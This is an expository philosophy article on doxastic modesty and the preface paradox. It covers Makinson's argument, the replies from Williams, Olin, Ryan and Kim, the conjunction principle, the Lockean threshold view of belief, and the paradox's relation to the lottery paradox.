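# Believing that some of one's own beliefs are false: doxastic modesty and the preface paradox

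## What a modest reasoner believes about itself

Doxastic modesty is the belief that some of one's own beliefs are false. ("Doxastic" means "having to do with belief".) It interests philosophers because it seems sensible but fits badly with everything else its holder believes. She thinks that her beliefs are not all true, yet she continues to hold every one of them. The best-known form of this puzzle is the preface paradox, which David Makinson stated in 1965. It is named for the preface in which an author admits that the book contains mistakes.

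Ruth is sixty and holds many thousands of beliefs, including that her street floods in heavy rain, that Tirana is the capital of Albania, and that her cousin sold the farm in 1998. Most are what philosophers call dispositional beliefs, which she holds without thinking about them. Only a handful are occurrent, meaning that she is actively assenting to them now. At fifty she held about as many beliefs, and some turned out to be wrong. She had thought that a divorced colleague was a widower and that some hay fever tablets were painkillers. The same was true at forty and at thirty. As far as she can tell, she has never held this many beliefs without at least one being false. She concludes that at least one of her present beliefs is false too, though she has no idea which.

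Ruth reasons by ordinary induction, from many past cases to the present one. Williams (2018), in *Once you think you're wrong, you must be right*, gives nearly the same argument and regards the evidence as strong enough that a rational person ought to draw the conclusion. Steinsvold (2020), in *Some Formal Semantics for Epistemic Modesty*, reaches the same conclusion from the record of human error, including the many false but rational beliefs in the history of science. However, Steinsvold notes that Simon Evnine argued in 2001 that such a belief is not rational.

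### The modesty statement

A modesty statement is a reasoner's statement that at least one belief in a given set of its own beliefs is false. The reasoner may be a person like Ruth or an idealised thinker with perfect logic. It can also be a formal theory if we treat the theory's theorems as an agent's conclusions, as *Languages with Self Reference II* does.

The statement is very weak in that it does not identify the false belief or give the number of false beliefs, so a single error among ten thousand is enough to make it true. It is also strong, because it is a flat assertion that there is an error. Several similar-sounding remarks lack one or the other of these features, and substituting them for the statement causes much confusion.

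People most often express modesty about their beliefs by saying "I might be wrong". A person could say this correctly even if all her beliefs were true, since it only reports a possibility. In *The Paradox of the Preface*, Makinson (1965) distinguishes his problem from one that A. M. MacIver raised in 1956, about a speaker who believes that there is a train at 10.15 but adds that he could be mistaken. Makinson's problem contains no words like "may" and "might", which MacIver's depends on, so an account of how such words work would not solve it.

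"I am probably wrong somewhere" comes closer, but it is still a different claim, just as "it will probably rain" differs from "it will rain". A dry day refutes only the second forecast. If all of Ruth's other beliefs were true, her "probably" could still be correct, given her record. Some philosophers think that a careful author should go no further than one of these weaker remarks. As Williams reports, A. R. Lacey argued in 1970 that modesty requires only "probably", and Sharon Ryan argued in 1991 that an author's evidence supports only "might". The article *Beliefs and Probabilities* likewise reads the author's admission as a statement about probability, meaning the kind of chance involved in rolling dice, and finds no inconsistency on that reading. Williams replies that this changes the example instead of dealing with it, since people do sincerely make the stronger claim. John Passmore,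 for example, wrote in the preface to *A Hundred Years of Philosophy* (1957) that the book "contains a large number of errors", with no "probably" attached. Whether or not he was entitled to say so, this was a modesty statement.

A third remark identifies a particular belief as false: "My belief that Tirana is the capital of Albania is false." It would be very strange for Ruth to say this while still believing that Tirana is the capital. Anyone who judges a particular belief false has a reason to drop it. A modesty statement doesn't identify which belief is false. It leaves Ruth exactly as confident about Tirana as about the farm, and as Williams points out, if it were a reason to give up either belief, it would be an equally good reason to give up all the rest.

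Modesty is also distinct from doubt about whether one's beliefs are rational, because a reasonable belief can be false. If Ruth reads a departure time off the station board and the board is wrong, she has a false belief but has made no mistake in reasoning. Williams allows for this in the inductive argument, which infers a present false belief from past ones, whether or not any of these beliefs is justified. A person can therefore think well of every method she uses and still expect to be wrong about something.

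Modesty in this sense is the belief that some of one's own beliefs are false. It is separate from the moral virtue of not overrating oneself, which Steinsvold discusses with reference to Owen Flanagan and Norvin Richards. A humble person may lack this belief because he has never considered the question, and even a vain person can hold it.

### Which beliefs the statement covers

The definition refers to "a given set" of beliefs, and much depends on which set it is. Book modesty concerns any listed set of claims, whether or not the list is a book. Williams describes someone who has tried to memorise the capitals of all 196 countries for a pub quiz. On many earlier occasions this person wrote out the list, checked it against an expert's, and found at least one mistake. On quiz night the contestant sincerely names all 196 capitals and then adds, just as sincerely, that at least one of the answers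 is wrong. The contestant believes each answer on good evidence, having an accurate memory and an expert source, and the earlier mistakes are good evidence that at least one answer is wrong.

Suppose an author believes every claim on a list and also believes that there is an error somewhere in the book. These beliefs can all be true if the error is in a claim missing from the list. Williams noticed this gap in the usual presentation of the preface paradox and closes it by having the author say "at least one of *these* is false", where "these" refers to the very statements the author has made. The contestant can do the same by saying "at least one of these 196".

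Total modesty, like that in Ruth's conclusion, concerns everything the reasoner believes. Makinson mentions an intermediate case, a philosopher who expects some of his present philosophical beliefs to turn out incorrect, which covers only one subject. An author can in principle go through the claims in a book one by one, but nobody can list everything she believes. Many of Ruth's beliefs are unconscious, and her perceptual beliefs change by the second as she watches a sunset or crosses a road. Making the list would also give her new beliefs about what she believes, which would have to go on the list too.

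The other change is self-reference. A preface usually comments on the body of the book, so the author's admission is outside the set of claims it describes. Ruth's modesty belief is itself one of her beliefs, but she can stipulate whether the set includes it. Williams treats the two options as separate cases, in which Ruth believes either that at least one of her beliefs *excluding this one* is false, or that at least one of her beliefs *including this one* is false.

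Suppose a reasoner believes the modesty statement and only two other things, that it is Tuesday and that the shop is open, and that both of these are true. If the modesty statement excludes itself, it is false, because the two beliefs it describes are true. If it includes itself, it is the only one of the three beliefs that could be false. But it says that one of them is false, so if it is false it is true, and if it is true it is false. Something is wrong with the supposition, and it takes a separate argument to say what.

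### Belief, credence and consistency

So far "belief" has meant an all-or-nothing attitude: Ruth either believes that Tirana is the capital or she doesn't. Philosophers also work with degrees of belief, usually called credences, which Titelbaum's *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief* counts as doxastic attitudes alongside belief, disbelief and certainty. A credence is a number between 0 and 1, and philosophers usually assume that a rational person's credences obey the laws of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* (2008) gives the example of Sophia, who believes that Vienna is the capital of Austria, and believes it at least twice as strongly as she believes that tomorrow will be sunny there. Her credences might be 0.98 and 0.4. The laws of probability then fix her credence that Vienna is *not* the capital at 0.02. They don't settle how high a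 credence has to be before Sophia counts as believing something outright, and several disputes about modesty depend on how that question is answered.

A set of beliefs is inconsistent if its members could not all be true together, even if no two of them contradict each other. Williams gives the example of a parent who tips 20 assorted balls into a tub, looking for one that will amuse a baby. The parent thinks "one of these is suitable", then picks up each ball in turn and thinks "that is unsuitable". These 21 beliefs cannot all be true, but any 20 of them can. Modesty statements produce sets that are inconsistent in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* uses the term "joint inconsistency" for such beliefs.

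An explicit contradiction is a belief in a claim together with a belief in its negation, such as believing both that all logic books are boring and that not all logic books are boring. Every explicit contradiction is an inconsistency, but the parent with the tub of balls has inconsistent beliefs without an explicit contradiction. Exactly one of the two beliefs about logic books is false, so half of them are guaranteed to be wrong. As few as one of the parent's 21 beliefs may be false, and with a longer list the guaranteed share of error would be smaller.

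A complication arises when the listed claims belong to logic. The encyclopedia's entry describes a student who has to pick a hundred truths from a list of tautologies (true by logic alone) and contradictions (false by logic alone). The student believes each of the hundred answers but modestly believes that at least one is wrong. If one is wrong, the student believes a contradiction, because the list contains no other kind of falsehood. If none is wrong, the modest belief is a contradiction. Either way, the student has at least one individual belief that could not possibly be true. Williams avoids the difficulty by keeping to contingent claims, which could have been either true or false, and most examples in the literature also use such claims.

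A reasoner's beliefs are closed under logic if the reasoner also believes everything that follows from them. Someone with closed beliefs who believes that every train on the line stops at the junction, and that the 10.15 is on the line, also believes that the 10.15 stops at the junction. Real people fall well short of this. Williams imagines a man who has just measured himself and believes that he is no taller than six feet. On good testimony, the man also believes that his mother's brother's only nephew is taller than six feet. He hasn't worked out that he must be that nephew. Williams's arguments are about human thinkers with these limits, whereas Steinsvold studies idealised thinkers and compares them to the perfect lines and planes of geometry, so an argument that works for one kind of thinker may fail for the other.

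### Notation

Logicians write *Bp* for "the reasoner believes *p*", where *p* stands for any claim. They write ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and" and → for "if … then". Let *p* be the claim that it is raining in Lima. *B*¬*p* means that Ruth believes it is not raining there, and ¬*Bp* means only that she lacks the belief that it is. If she has never thought about Lima, ¬*Bp* is true and *B*¬*p* is false. An explicit contradiction in her beliefs is written *Bp* ∧ *B*¬*p*. *B* can also be repeated, so *BBp* means that she believes that she believes *p*.

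Total modesty needs one more symbol, ∃*p*, for "there is some claim *p* such that". In Steinsvold the axiom of epistemic modesty, with *B* in place of the box that the original uses for rational belief, is

*B* ∃*p* (*Bp* ∧ ¬*p*).

In words, the reasoner believes that some claim it believes is false. The formula does not exempt the modesty belief, so this is the version that includes itself. Swapping the first two symbols changes the meaning to ∃*p* *B*(*Bp* ∧ ¬*p*), which says that there is a particular claim of which the reasoner believes "I believe this, and it is false", as in the strange remark about Tirana.

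The word "modest" has another sense in the logical literature. It comes up in Raymond Smullyan's *Forever Undecided* (1987), a book of logic puzzles about what reasoners can believe about themselves. Smullyan calls a reasoner conceited if, for every claim *p*, it believes "if I believe *p*, then *p* is true" (*Bp* → *p*). He calls it modest if it believes this only for claims it already believes. A reasoner can be modest in this sense without ever supposing that it has made a mistake.

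## The preface paradox as Makinson stated it

Makinson set out the paradox in three pages of the journal *Analysis* in June 1965. He begins with academic authors' habit of thanking colleagues in a preface and then taking responsibility for any remaining errors. An author who writes this admits little, since there may be no errors. But some authors imply that there are errors. Makinson's example is R. L. Wilder, who wrote in *Introduction to the Foundations of Mathematics* (1952) that "the errors and shortcomings to be found herein" were not the fault of the people who had advised him. Makinson thinks that taking responsibility is usually a social ritual, but that the admission of error is often a sincere statement of belief.

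### The argument

Suppose that a book consists of the statements *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ. The argument then has four steps.

1. The author believes each of *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ, and each of these beliefs is rational.
2. Readers and reviewers have found errors in the author's earlier books, so she also believes, rationally, that not everything in this one is true.
3. To say that not everything in the book is true is to say that at least one of *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ is false, or in symbols ¬(*s*₁ ∧ … ∧ *s*ₙ).
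4. The *n* + 1 statements *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ and ¬(*s*₁ ∧ … ∧ *s*ₙ) cannot all be true.

The author therefore rationally holds beliefs that cannot all be true. Makinson assumes the first step without defending it. He supports the second from experience, since an author who has found that some statements she once believed were false has good grounds for thinking that her latest book contains errors she hasn't detected.

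Suppose a short book makes only three claims about a town: its bridge opened in 1871, its mill burned down in 1902, and its mayor in 1910 was a brewer. The preface adds that at least one of these claims is false. If the mayor was a baker and the other two claims are true, then three of the four statements are true, counting the preface. But the four statements are inconsistent, because the preface is false if all three claims are true.

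Makinson stresses that the author knows his beliefs are inconsistent. People often hold inconsistent beliefs because they have failed to notice a conflict, and few philosophers would call them irrational for that alone. In her 1991 doctoral dissertation, *Rational Belief in the Impossible*, Sharon Ryan argues that it can be rational to believe an inconsistent set of statements, but not a set that one knows to be inconsistent. Makinson's author seems to believe just such a set and still behave sensibly.

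Makinson's second example is the philosopher mentioned earlier, who expects some of his present philosophical beliefs to turn out incorrect. A philosopher who declared that all his views were correct would seem rash. One who declined to say so would be playing safe, and one who said that some of them were wrong would be "simply being sensible and honest", even though his beliefs would be inconsistent.

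These examples conflict with a long tradition that holds that consistency is essential to rationality and that inconsistent beliefs are always unreasonable. Olin calls this view "the conservative position" in *The preface paradox, fallibility and probability*. Makinson calls the case a paradox because he finds both this view and the examples hard to reject.

Makinson's problem differs from MacIver's in more than its lack of words like "may" and "might". One can argue that nobody could really be in the state of mind of MacIver's speaker, who believes something but adds that he could be wrong. Makinson's author seems to be in a familiar state of mind, and the puzzle is how it can be rational. Makinson's problem also needs several beliefs, while MacIver's needs only one. If a book contained a single statement, a preface saying that it was false would contradict it, and nobody would think the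 author sensible.

### Makinson's own answer

The two obvious ways out are to show that the author is irrational after all or to give up the demand for consistency. Makinson finds neither entirely satisfactory and tentatively offers a third. People describe individual beliefs as rational, but they also describe sets of beliefs that way, for example when they assess someone's position on a subject. Let *b*₁, …, *b*ₙ be the author's beliefs in the statements of the book, and let *b*ₙ₊₁ be the belief she expresses in the preface. The claim that it is rational for her to believe all these things could mean that each of the *n* + 1 beliefs is rational or that the set of them is rational. The second claim is stronger, just as the claim that a lift can hold ten people together is stronger than the claim that it can hold each of them alone.

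Makinson argues that the example shows only that each belief is rational. He finds this surprising but not paradoxical, and he thinks it seems paradoxical because people mistake it for a proof that the set is rational. Midway through the paper he writes that the author is "being rational though inconsistent", and Williams takes this to be his conclusion. By the last page, however, Makinson is more guarded and accepts that the author's beliefs as a whole are not rational. He points out the "perhaps unwelcome" implication that she must change her beliefs if she is to have a rational set.

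He doesn't say which belief she should change, and there is no good candidate. If she drops the belief she states in the preface, the errors in her earlier books are still evidence for it. She could instead drop one claim from the book, say *s*₁. Her beliefs would then be consistent, but the remaining claims and the preface together imply that *s*₁ is false, so she would be committed to *s*₁ being the book's only error, even though she picked it arbitrarily. Her record would also give her almost as much reason to expect an error among the other *n* − 1 claims as among all *n*, and if she came to believe there was one, her beliefs would be inconsistent again.

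In *The preface paradox dissolved* (1987), Williams described this as a conflict between the author's right to keep her rational beliefs and her apparent duty to give up at least one member of any inconsistent set. In 2018 he denied that she has any such duty. Someone who believes both *p* and ¬*p* knows which question to reconsider, and if the evidence doesn't settle it, he should give up both beliefs. The author knows only that there is an error somewhere. She has a motive to check her evidence again, but if checking changes nothing, she has no reason to revise one claim rather than another. If she suspended judgement on all of them, she could lose many true beliefs. Williams concludes that she is not at fault if she keeps all her claims.

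### Whether the author should say less

Anyone who wants to keep the demand for consistency can try to weaken the preface. Lacey's "probably" would do this, because a book can be free of errors even if the author's evidence made an error probable. Williams replies that authors do sincerely make the unqualified claim that their books contain errors, as Passmore did in the preface discussed earlier. Passmore's sincerity shows that an author can believe this, but Lacey could agree and still maintain that a careful author would believe something weaker. The dispute therefore depends on how strong an author's evidence of error can be.

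According to Williams, Ryan answers that the evidence supports only the belief that the book might contain an error. Williams replies that the strength of the evidence depends on the author's record, which we can imagine being as long as we like. An author who has written forty similar books by similar methods, and has later found a mistake in every one, has very good reason to expect a mistake in the forty-first. Williams also rejects the view that she may conclude only that there is "probably" one. On the classical view of induction, good evidence supports the conclusion that something is true, even though it doesn't guarantee it. Williams imagines someone terrified that all the oxygen in the room will rush into one corner and suffocate everybody. A friend who knows how tiny the chance is will say "That won't happen". Saying only that it was very unlikely would give less reassurance than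 the facts allow.

In *This paper surely contains some errors*, Kim notes that in actual prefaces authors tend to write that a book "undoubtedly" contains a few errors or is "bound to" contain some. Makinson himself paraphrases them as saying that there will "inevitably" be mistakes. Kim therefore doubts Makinson's claim that modal words ("may", "might") have nothing to do with the problem. He compares the author to Bill, a physics student who says that surely quantum mechanics is false. Bill has no experiment to point to. By saying "surely", he appeals to evidence that he expects to exist but doesn't have, and it would be out of place for him to say flatly that the theory is false. Kim thinks authors are in the same position. A flat "there are errors in this book" sounds odd because the author lacks the evidence to assert it, and without that evidence it isn't rational for her to believe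 it either.

Kim goes too far in saying that authors never make the flat claim. Passmore made it, and Wilder wrote that the errors in his book "are present". Kim considers another possible explanation for why the flat claim sometimes sounds odd, which is that it suggests the author knows where the errors are. The oddness goes away if she adds that she doesn't know. Kim replies that Bill could add something similar, but would then be admitting that he had no relevant evidence. But the author has something that Bill may lack, which is a set of her own books with the corrections marked in them. Kim suggests that if such a record does count as evidence, the author is like someone holding lottery tickets, and the first step of Makinson's argument fails because she would not be rational in believing each of the claims in her book.

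### Whether evidence of error undermines each claim

The comparison with lotteries comes from a strategy that Ryan developed in the 1990s. In *The Epistemic Virtues of Consistency*, Ryan describes Monty, who holds a ticket in a fair lottery with a million tickets and exactly one winner. His ticket has a one in a million chance of winning, but Ryan denies that he is justified in believing that it will lose, because he also knows that one of these unlikely tickets will win and can't tell which. He is justified in believing only that his ticket will *probably* lose.

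Ryan offers a parallel. People who leave a room normally have every reason to believe that the furniture will stay there. But Smith has learned from a therapist that her husband Jones will throw the furniture out of the window, without warning, on one of the next million days. Ryan says that Smith is no longer justified in believing, of any particular day, that the furniture will stay put, even though this is overwhelmingly likely on each day.

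If the same is true of books, then an author with strong evidence of an error somewhere cannot rationally believe any of the individual claims. This would remove the inconsistency, but most experienced historians have such evidence, and it would be strange to conclude that none of them may believe what they have written. The comparison is also imperfect, because Monty's only evidence is the odds, which are the same for every ticket, while a historian may have a parish register for one claim and a newspaper report for another. Kim also points out that some ticket is certain to win, whereas the author has no conclusive evidence that any of her claims is false.

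Christopher New raised a milder version of the objection in 1978. As Williams reports it, New argued that evidence of an error in the book lowers the probability of every claim equally, so the author may believe only that each claim is probably true. Williams replies that evidence against a whole set of claims need not be evidence against any member of it. Suppose Carlos and Natasha are assassins who have always preferred to work alone. This makes it unlikely that they *both* murdered a certain senator, but in Williams's view it doesn't make either of them a less likely suspect. A second example uses three urns, each containing 50 white balls and 150 black ones. If someone draws one ball from each urn, each ball is probably black, since its chance of being black is 3/4. The chance that all three are black is 3/4 × 3/4 × 3/4, or about 0.42, so they are probably not all black.

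Williams adds that even if New is right that each claim becomes less probable, the reduction may be minuscule. Suppose a list contains 196 claims, each with a 99 per cent chance of being true independently of the others. The chance that all of them are true is 0.99¹⁹⁶, or about 14 per cent. If a person then learns for certain that at least one is false, her confidence in each should fall from 99 per cent to about 98.8 per cent. If the list had only two such claims, her confidence in each should fall to just under 50 per cent. New's objection is therefore a good one against the preface to a work that makes only two claims, but it has little force against the preface to a long book.

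### The induction from past errors

Olin attacks the inference from past mistakes to present ones. She usually discusses it as an argument about all of a person's justified beliefs, and treats the preface as a special case. In *A Case Against Closure* (Olin 2005), she argues that if a method of forming beliefs has led to error before, it is not perfectly reliable, but it doesn't follow that the method has any dependable connection with falsehood. Suppose that someone reads tea leaves and arrives at a list of predictions. If the poor record of tea-leaf reading gave us reason to think that at least one of these was false, then tea leaves would be a source of information about the future, because "not all of these things will happen" is itself a claim about the future. Olin finds this absurd, and thinks that the readings are irrelevant to what will happen.

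Williams, answering an earlier version of the argument, replies that tea leaves are a guide neither to truth nor to falsehood, whereas perception, memory and testimony are guides to truth that sometimes fail. The induction needs only the assumption that they will go on failing sometimes. This seems right, because an author's record is informative in a way that tea leaves are not. Anyone would expect at least one of twenty unrelated tea-leaf predictions to fail, but only because twenty guesses seldom all come true. An author's record shows how often mistakes survive her research and checking, and if her earlier books had all proved flawless, she would have much less reason to expect an error in this one.

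Although Olin rejects the induction, she thinks that fallible people should be somewhat modest. They should not believe that all their justified beliefs are true, but they may withhold judgement rather than believe that some are false. An author who followed this advice would neither claim nor deny that her book was free of error, and her beliefs would be consistent. She would resemble the philosopher who, in Makinson's phrase, is playing safe. Whether she *ought* to play safe again depends on her evidence. If all her earlier books contained mistakes, it is hard to see why she should withhold judgement about this one.

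Olin's other objection, as Williams reports it, is that if past errors justify an author in concluding that her new book contains a falsehood, they justify everyone else in concluding it too. A reader who knew that David and other authors had made mistakes could infer that not all the statements in David's latest book were true, and then do the same for Jennifer's. Olin remarks that this is not the sort of information one expects to acquire from reading careful and serious books. Williams agrees, but points out that the reader can acquire it without reading the new book, just from knowing that David has written many similar books by similar methods, that they contained errors, and that the new one makes a very large number of statements. The conclusion is also limited, since inferring that the book contains an error does not refute any particular statement in it.

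The large number of statements is a second reason to expect errors, and it doesn't depend on the author's past. Williams quotes Hazel Barnes, who wrote in her translation of Sartre's *Being and Nothingness* that "In a work as long as this there are certain to be mistakes". Olin, in *Consistency and Epistemic Probability*, separates this argument from the induction and considers it the more serious threat to consistency. The chance that *p* and *q* are both true is the chance of *p* multiplied by the chance of *q* given *p*, so each added claim that is less than certain given the claims before it lowers the chance that all of them are true. With enough claims, at least one is very probably false.

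In Olin's counterexample, a laboratory tests a very long list of natural remedies for AIDS. For each remedy, the researchers gather strong evidence that it is not a cure. Each finding has a small chance of being wrong, so if the list is long enough, it is highly probable that at least one is wrong and that there is therefore a natural cure for AIDS. Olin considers it absurd that entirely negative results could justify this belief. She concludes that the strength of a person's evidence does not obey the usual laws of probability. As an alternative, she considers the rule that an "and" statement is exactly as probable as its least probable part, and an "or" statement exactly as probable as its most probable part. But she admits that the rule doesn't always work. In an election with three candidates and no favourite, "one of the three will win" is far more probable than any of its parts.

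The laboratory example is weaker evidence against the usual laws than Olin supposes. According to those laws, each negative result makes it less likely that the list contains a cure, so the results don't count in favour of one. A cure may still be probable after these results, but only if the list is long enough and the small remaining doubts are largely independent. The doubts may well not be independent in the medical case, because if no natural substance acts on the virus, all the findings are correct. Mistakes about the dates of unrelated events are much closer to being independent, so the argument from length is a good one for a long book of such claims.

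### The gap in the third step

All these objections leave unchallenged Makinson's third step, which moves from "not everything in this book is true" to "at least one of *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ is false". These claims differ because the error may be in a statement that is not on the list. The author of the book about the town may also have written, on a page she has forgotten, that the church has two bells. If it has three, she can be right that the book contains an error even if her statements about the bridge, the mill and the mayor are all true.

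Williams says that this mistake seems to have gone unnoticed for a long time, but Olin made the logical point in 2005 and noted that Simon Evnine had taken the same view in an earlier paper. She also identified the premise needed to get from *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ to "everything in this book is true", which is that *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ are all the statements in the book. If the author doesn't believe this premise, her beliefs need not be inconsistent. As Kim reports, Evnine argued in 1999 that rationality does not require an author to keep an accurate inventory of everything she has written. Kim agrees but doesn't think this solves the paradox. An author could use a computer to keep a complete list of her claims and record that she accepts each one, and it would still be reasonable for her to write the usual preface.

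Williams looks for a case that doesn't need such an unusual author. The preface could deny the conjunction by saying "It is false that *s*₁ and *s*₂ and …" all the way to *sₙ*, but Passmore's preface would then have to reproduce the whole of *A Hundred Years of Philosophy* after "It is false that". Nobody could hold such a thought in mind, and Williams accepts the philosopher John Searle's principle that a person can believe only what she is able to think. A better repair, described earlier, is for the author to say that at least one of *these* is false. A person can think this about a large collection without thinking of every item in it, just as the parent can think that one of the balls in the tub is suitable without thinking of each ball.

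Even with this repair, Williams doubts that a book is the best example. For each statement to be justified, the statements should be consistent with one another, since otherwise the evidence for some would be evidence against others. Books also contain questions and other sentences that state nothing. A book made up entirely of mutually consistent statements would be unusual, but a list could easily consist of them.

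### The 196 capitals

This is why Williams turns to the pub quiz contestant, who names the capitals of 196 countries. She has the same kind of evidence for every answer, an accurate memory of an expert's list. No answer counts against any other, because the name of one country's capital has no bearing on another's.

Her evidence for the final remark, that at least one of these answers is wrong, comes instead from the mistakes in her earlier attempts. She no longer remembers which capitals she got wrong. If she remembered always getting the same country wrong, she could withdraw that answer and stand by the rest.

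Her memory can be accurate even if she has made a mistake in every list. If she gets exactly one capital wrong each time, she is still right about 195 answers out of 196, or 99.5 per cent. The same history supports both her confidence in each answer and her confidence that the list contains an error.

The gap in Makinson's third step does not arise here. "These 196 statements" refers to the answers the contestant has just given, and she knows there are no others. Her 196 answers and her final remark cannot all be true, and she can see this. The earlier objections also look weaker in her case. It would be timid to say only that an error was possible after so many imperfect attempts. If Ryan's treatment of lotteries applied to her, she could not rationally believe that Tirana is the capital of Albania, even though she remembers it from an expert's list. Williams concludes that rationality seems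 to require her to believe both the answers and the final remark.

He concedes, however, that the case is open to one more objection from Olin. The final remark and the other 195 answers together imply that Kabul is *not* the capital of Afghanistan. If the conjunction principle lets the contestant combine those 196 beliefs into one rational belief, she can apparently infer, and rationally believe, that Kabul is not the capital, while her belief that it is the capital remains as rational as before.

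## From belief in each claim to belief in all of them

Olin's objection about Kabul works only if the contestant may combine 196 separate beliefs into one. The conjunction principle would allow this: if it is rational to believe *p* and rational to believe *q*, then it is rational to believe "*p* and *q*". The principle seems too obvious to need a defence in ordinary cases. A historian with good reason to believe that the bridge opened in 1871, and good reason to believe that the mill burned down in 1902, needs no further research before believing both. But an author who applies the principle often enough ends up contradicting herself.

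### How the contradiction arises

Let *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ be the statements in a book, and read *Bp* here as "it is rational for the author to believe *p*".

1. *Bs*₁, *Bs*₂, …, *Bs*ₙ. The author rationally believes each statement.
2. *B*¬(*s*₁ ∧ … ∧ *s*ₙ). She rationally believes that they are not all true.
3. *B*(*s*₁ ∧ *s*₂), from *Bs*₁ and *Bs*₂ by the conjunction principle.
4. *B*(*s*₁ ∧ *s*₂ ∧ *s*₃), from line 3 and *Bs*₃ by the same principle.
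5. *B*(*s*₁ ∧ … ∧ *s*ₙ), after *n* − 1 uses of the principle in all.
6. *B*[(*s*₁ ∧ … ∧ *s*ₙ) ∧ ¬(*s*₁ ∧ … ∧ *s*ₙ)], from lines 5 and 2 by one more use.

The first two lines describe inconsistent beliefs but no explicit contradiction. Lines 2 and 5 together form an explicit contradiction, and line 6 states it as a single claim that cannot be true. A few philosophers, such as Graham Priest, think that one can rationally believe some contradictions. But Lissia and Sprenger (2024) point out in *The Epistemic and the Deontic Preface Paradox* that this is easier to accept for sentences like "this sentence is false" than for a historian's claims about the past. Anyone who finds line 6 irrational must reject line 1, line 2 or the conjunction principle.

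Henry Kyburg, who published a similar derivation about lotteries in 1961, rejected the principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought it is irrational to believe something that is necessarily false, but can be rational to hold a set of beliefs that is bound to include a falsehood. He later joked that people who insist on combining beliefs in every context suffer from "conjunctivitis". The joke appears in Makinson (2012), *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, where Makinson returns to his puzzle after nearly fifty years and sides with Kyburg on this point. Makinson also found that F. P. Ramsey had anticipated the puzzle in a two-page manuscript from 1929. Ramsey wrote that we contradict ourselves if we assert many things and add that one of them is false, but that we can be "nearly certain that one is false and nearly certain of each".

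### Belief as high credence

Ramsey's remark is about near-certainty, and numbers make it easier to see why the principle might fail. Suppose Edith, a local historian, writes a book of unrelated claims about her town. Her credence in each is 0.99, and the claims are independent, so learning that one was true would not affect her confidence in another. Suppose also that she believes a claim outright when her credence in it is at least 0.95. Her beliefs about the book as a whole then depend on how many claims it contains.

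| Claims in the book | Credence that all are true | Credence that at least one is false | What Edith believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9900 | 0.0100 | The claim is true |
| 5 | 0.9510 | 0.0490 | All are true |
| 6 | 0.9415 | 0.0585 | Neither |
| 100 | 0.3660 | 0.6340 | Neither |
| 299 | 0.0495 | 0.9505 | At least one is false |

Edith's rule is an instance of the Lockean thesis, named after John Locke. The thesis says it is rational to believe a claim exactly when one's rational credence in it reaches a fixed threshold. *Stability and Scepticism in the Modelling of Doxastic States* calls this the most natural way to connect belief with credence but identifies two serious drawbacks: beliefs are no longer closed under conjunction, and they may be inconsistent.

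In Edith's case, these drawbacks appear at very different book lengths. The conjunction principle fails as soon as the book has six claims, because she believes each of them but not all six together. Her beliefs are still consistent, since she doesn't believe that any of the six is false. They remain consistent at 100 claims, where she thinks an error is more likely than not but isn't confident enough to believe there is one. They become inconsistent only at the 299th claim. A defender of the Lockean thesis therefore has to explain why conjunction fails even in short books whose authors have no modest beliefs.

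Raising the threshold to any value below 1 doesn't remove the problem, because a long enough book of independent claims, each slightly uncertain, will still produce both effects. A threshold of exactly 1 would preserve the conjunction principle, since the laws of probability require anyone who gives several claims a credence of 1 to give their conjunction a credence of 1 too. However, Edith would then believe nothing in her own book. Makinson reports that Kyburg made this objection in 1963, saying that such a standard would leave us with almost no beliefs about the world.

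Another option is to stop talking about belief and describe Edith only in terms of credences. She has a high credence in each claim and a low one in their conjunction, as the laws of probability require. Cevolani (2017), in *Fallibilism, verisimilitude, and the Preface Paradox*, objects that this solution makes talk of belief meaningless, although both science and everyday reasoning seem to need it. Using only credences may not remove the puzzle either. Kauss (2021), in *Context-sensitivity and the Preface Paradox for credence*, argues that if we can be rationally certain of many things, a preface paradox arises for credences as well. A person who was certain of each of ten thousand everyday facts would have to be certain that she had made no mistake about any of them, which seems immodest.

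### Reading the threshold from a person's beliefs

Nobody knows offhand whether her own threshold is 0.95 or 0.93. In *Mind* in 1999, James Hawthorne and Luc Bovens used the two paradoxes to address this difficulty. They accepted the Lockean thesis and asked what can be inferred about a person's credences from her outright beliefs. She can report how many claims she will believe jointly, and how many it takes before she believes that there is an error among them, without mentioning a number between 0 and 1.

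A lottery is the simplest way to measure a person's threshold for belief. In a fair lottery with 20 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.95 chance of losing. With 19 tickets, the chance is about 0.947. If Edith believes of each ticket in the larger lottery that it will lose, but does not believe this of the tickets in the smaller one, her threshold is between 0.947 and 0.95.

Suppose Edith is equally confident of every claim in her book and regards the claims as independent. She is willing to believe any five of them jointly but not six, and she believes that a list of 299 contains an error but does not believe this of a list of 298. From these facts alone, we can infer that her credence in each claim is very close to 0.99 and her threshold for belief is close to 0.95. If her credence in each claim were only 0.98, a threshold that let her believe five claims jointly but not six would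 also make her believe that any list of 120 contained an error.

Although the conjunction principle fails on this approach, the threshold determines how far a person can safely combine her beliefs and limits how they can be inconsistent. If some claims cannot all be true, then her doubts about them (1 minus her credence in each) must add up to at least 1. When every belief has a credence of at least 0.95, each doubt is at most 0.05, so an inconsistent set must contain at least 20 beliefs. Edith can therefore never believe both *p* and ¬*p*, or three or four claims that cannot all be true.

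The weakness of the approach is that real people don't have such exact limits. If Edith were asked how many claims she would believe jointly, she might say "a handful" one day and "perhaps ten" another. Makinson compares the problem to the ancient puzzle about how many hairs a man can have and still be bald. He thinks any exact cut-off is partly a convention, although there can be good reasons for setting it high or low.

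### Books and lottery tickets

Kyburg's original example was a lottery with a million tickets and one winner, like the one in which Ryan's Monty holds a ticket. By the Lockean thesis, it is rational to believe of each ticket that it will lose. The conjunction principle then makes it rational to believe that no ticket will win, which contradicts the rules of the lottery. The argument has the same logic as lines 1 to 6 above. It matters how close the two cases are, because the discussion of Ryan showed that one's view of lottery tickets can change one's view of books.

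The lottery paradox needs a rule that connects belief with probability, such as the Lockean thesis, because a ticket holder's only reason to think that her ticket will lose is that it probably will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the preface paradox doesn't need such a rule, because an author can infer from her past mistakes that her new book contains some too. Rejecting the Lockean thesis might therefore remove the lottery paradox but leave the preface paradox in place.

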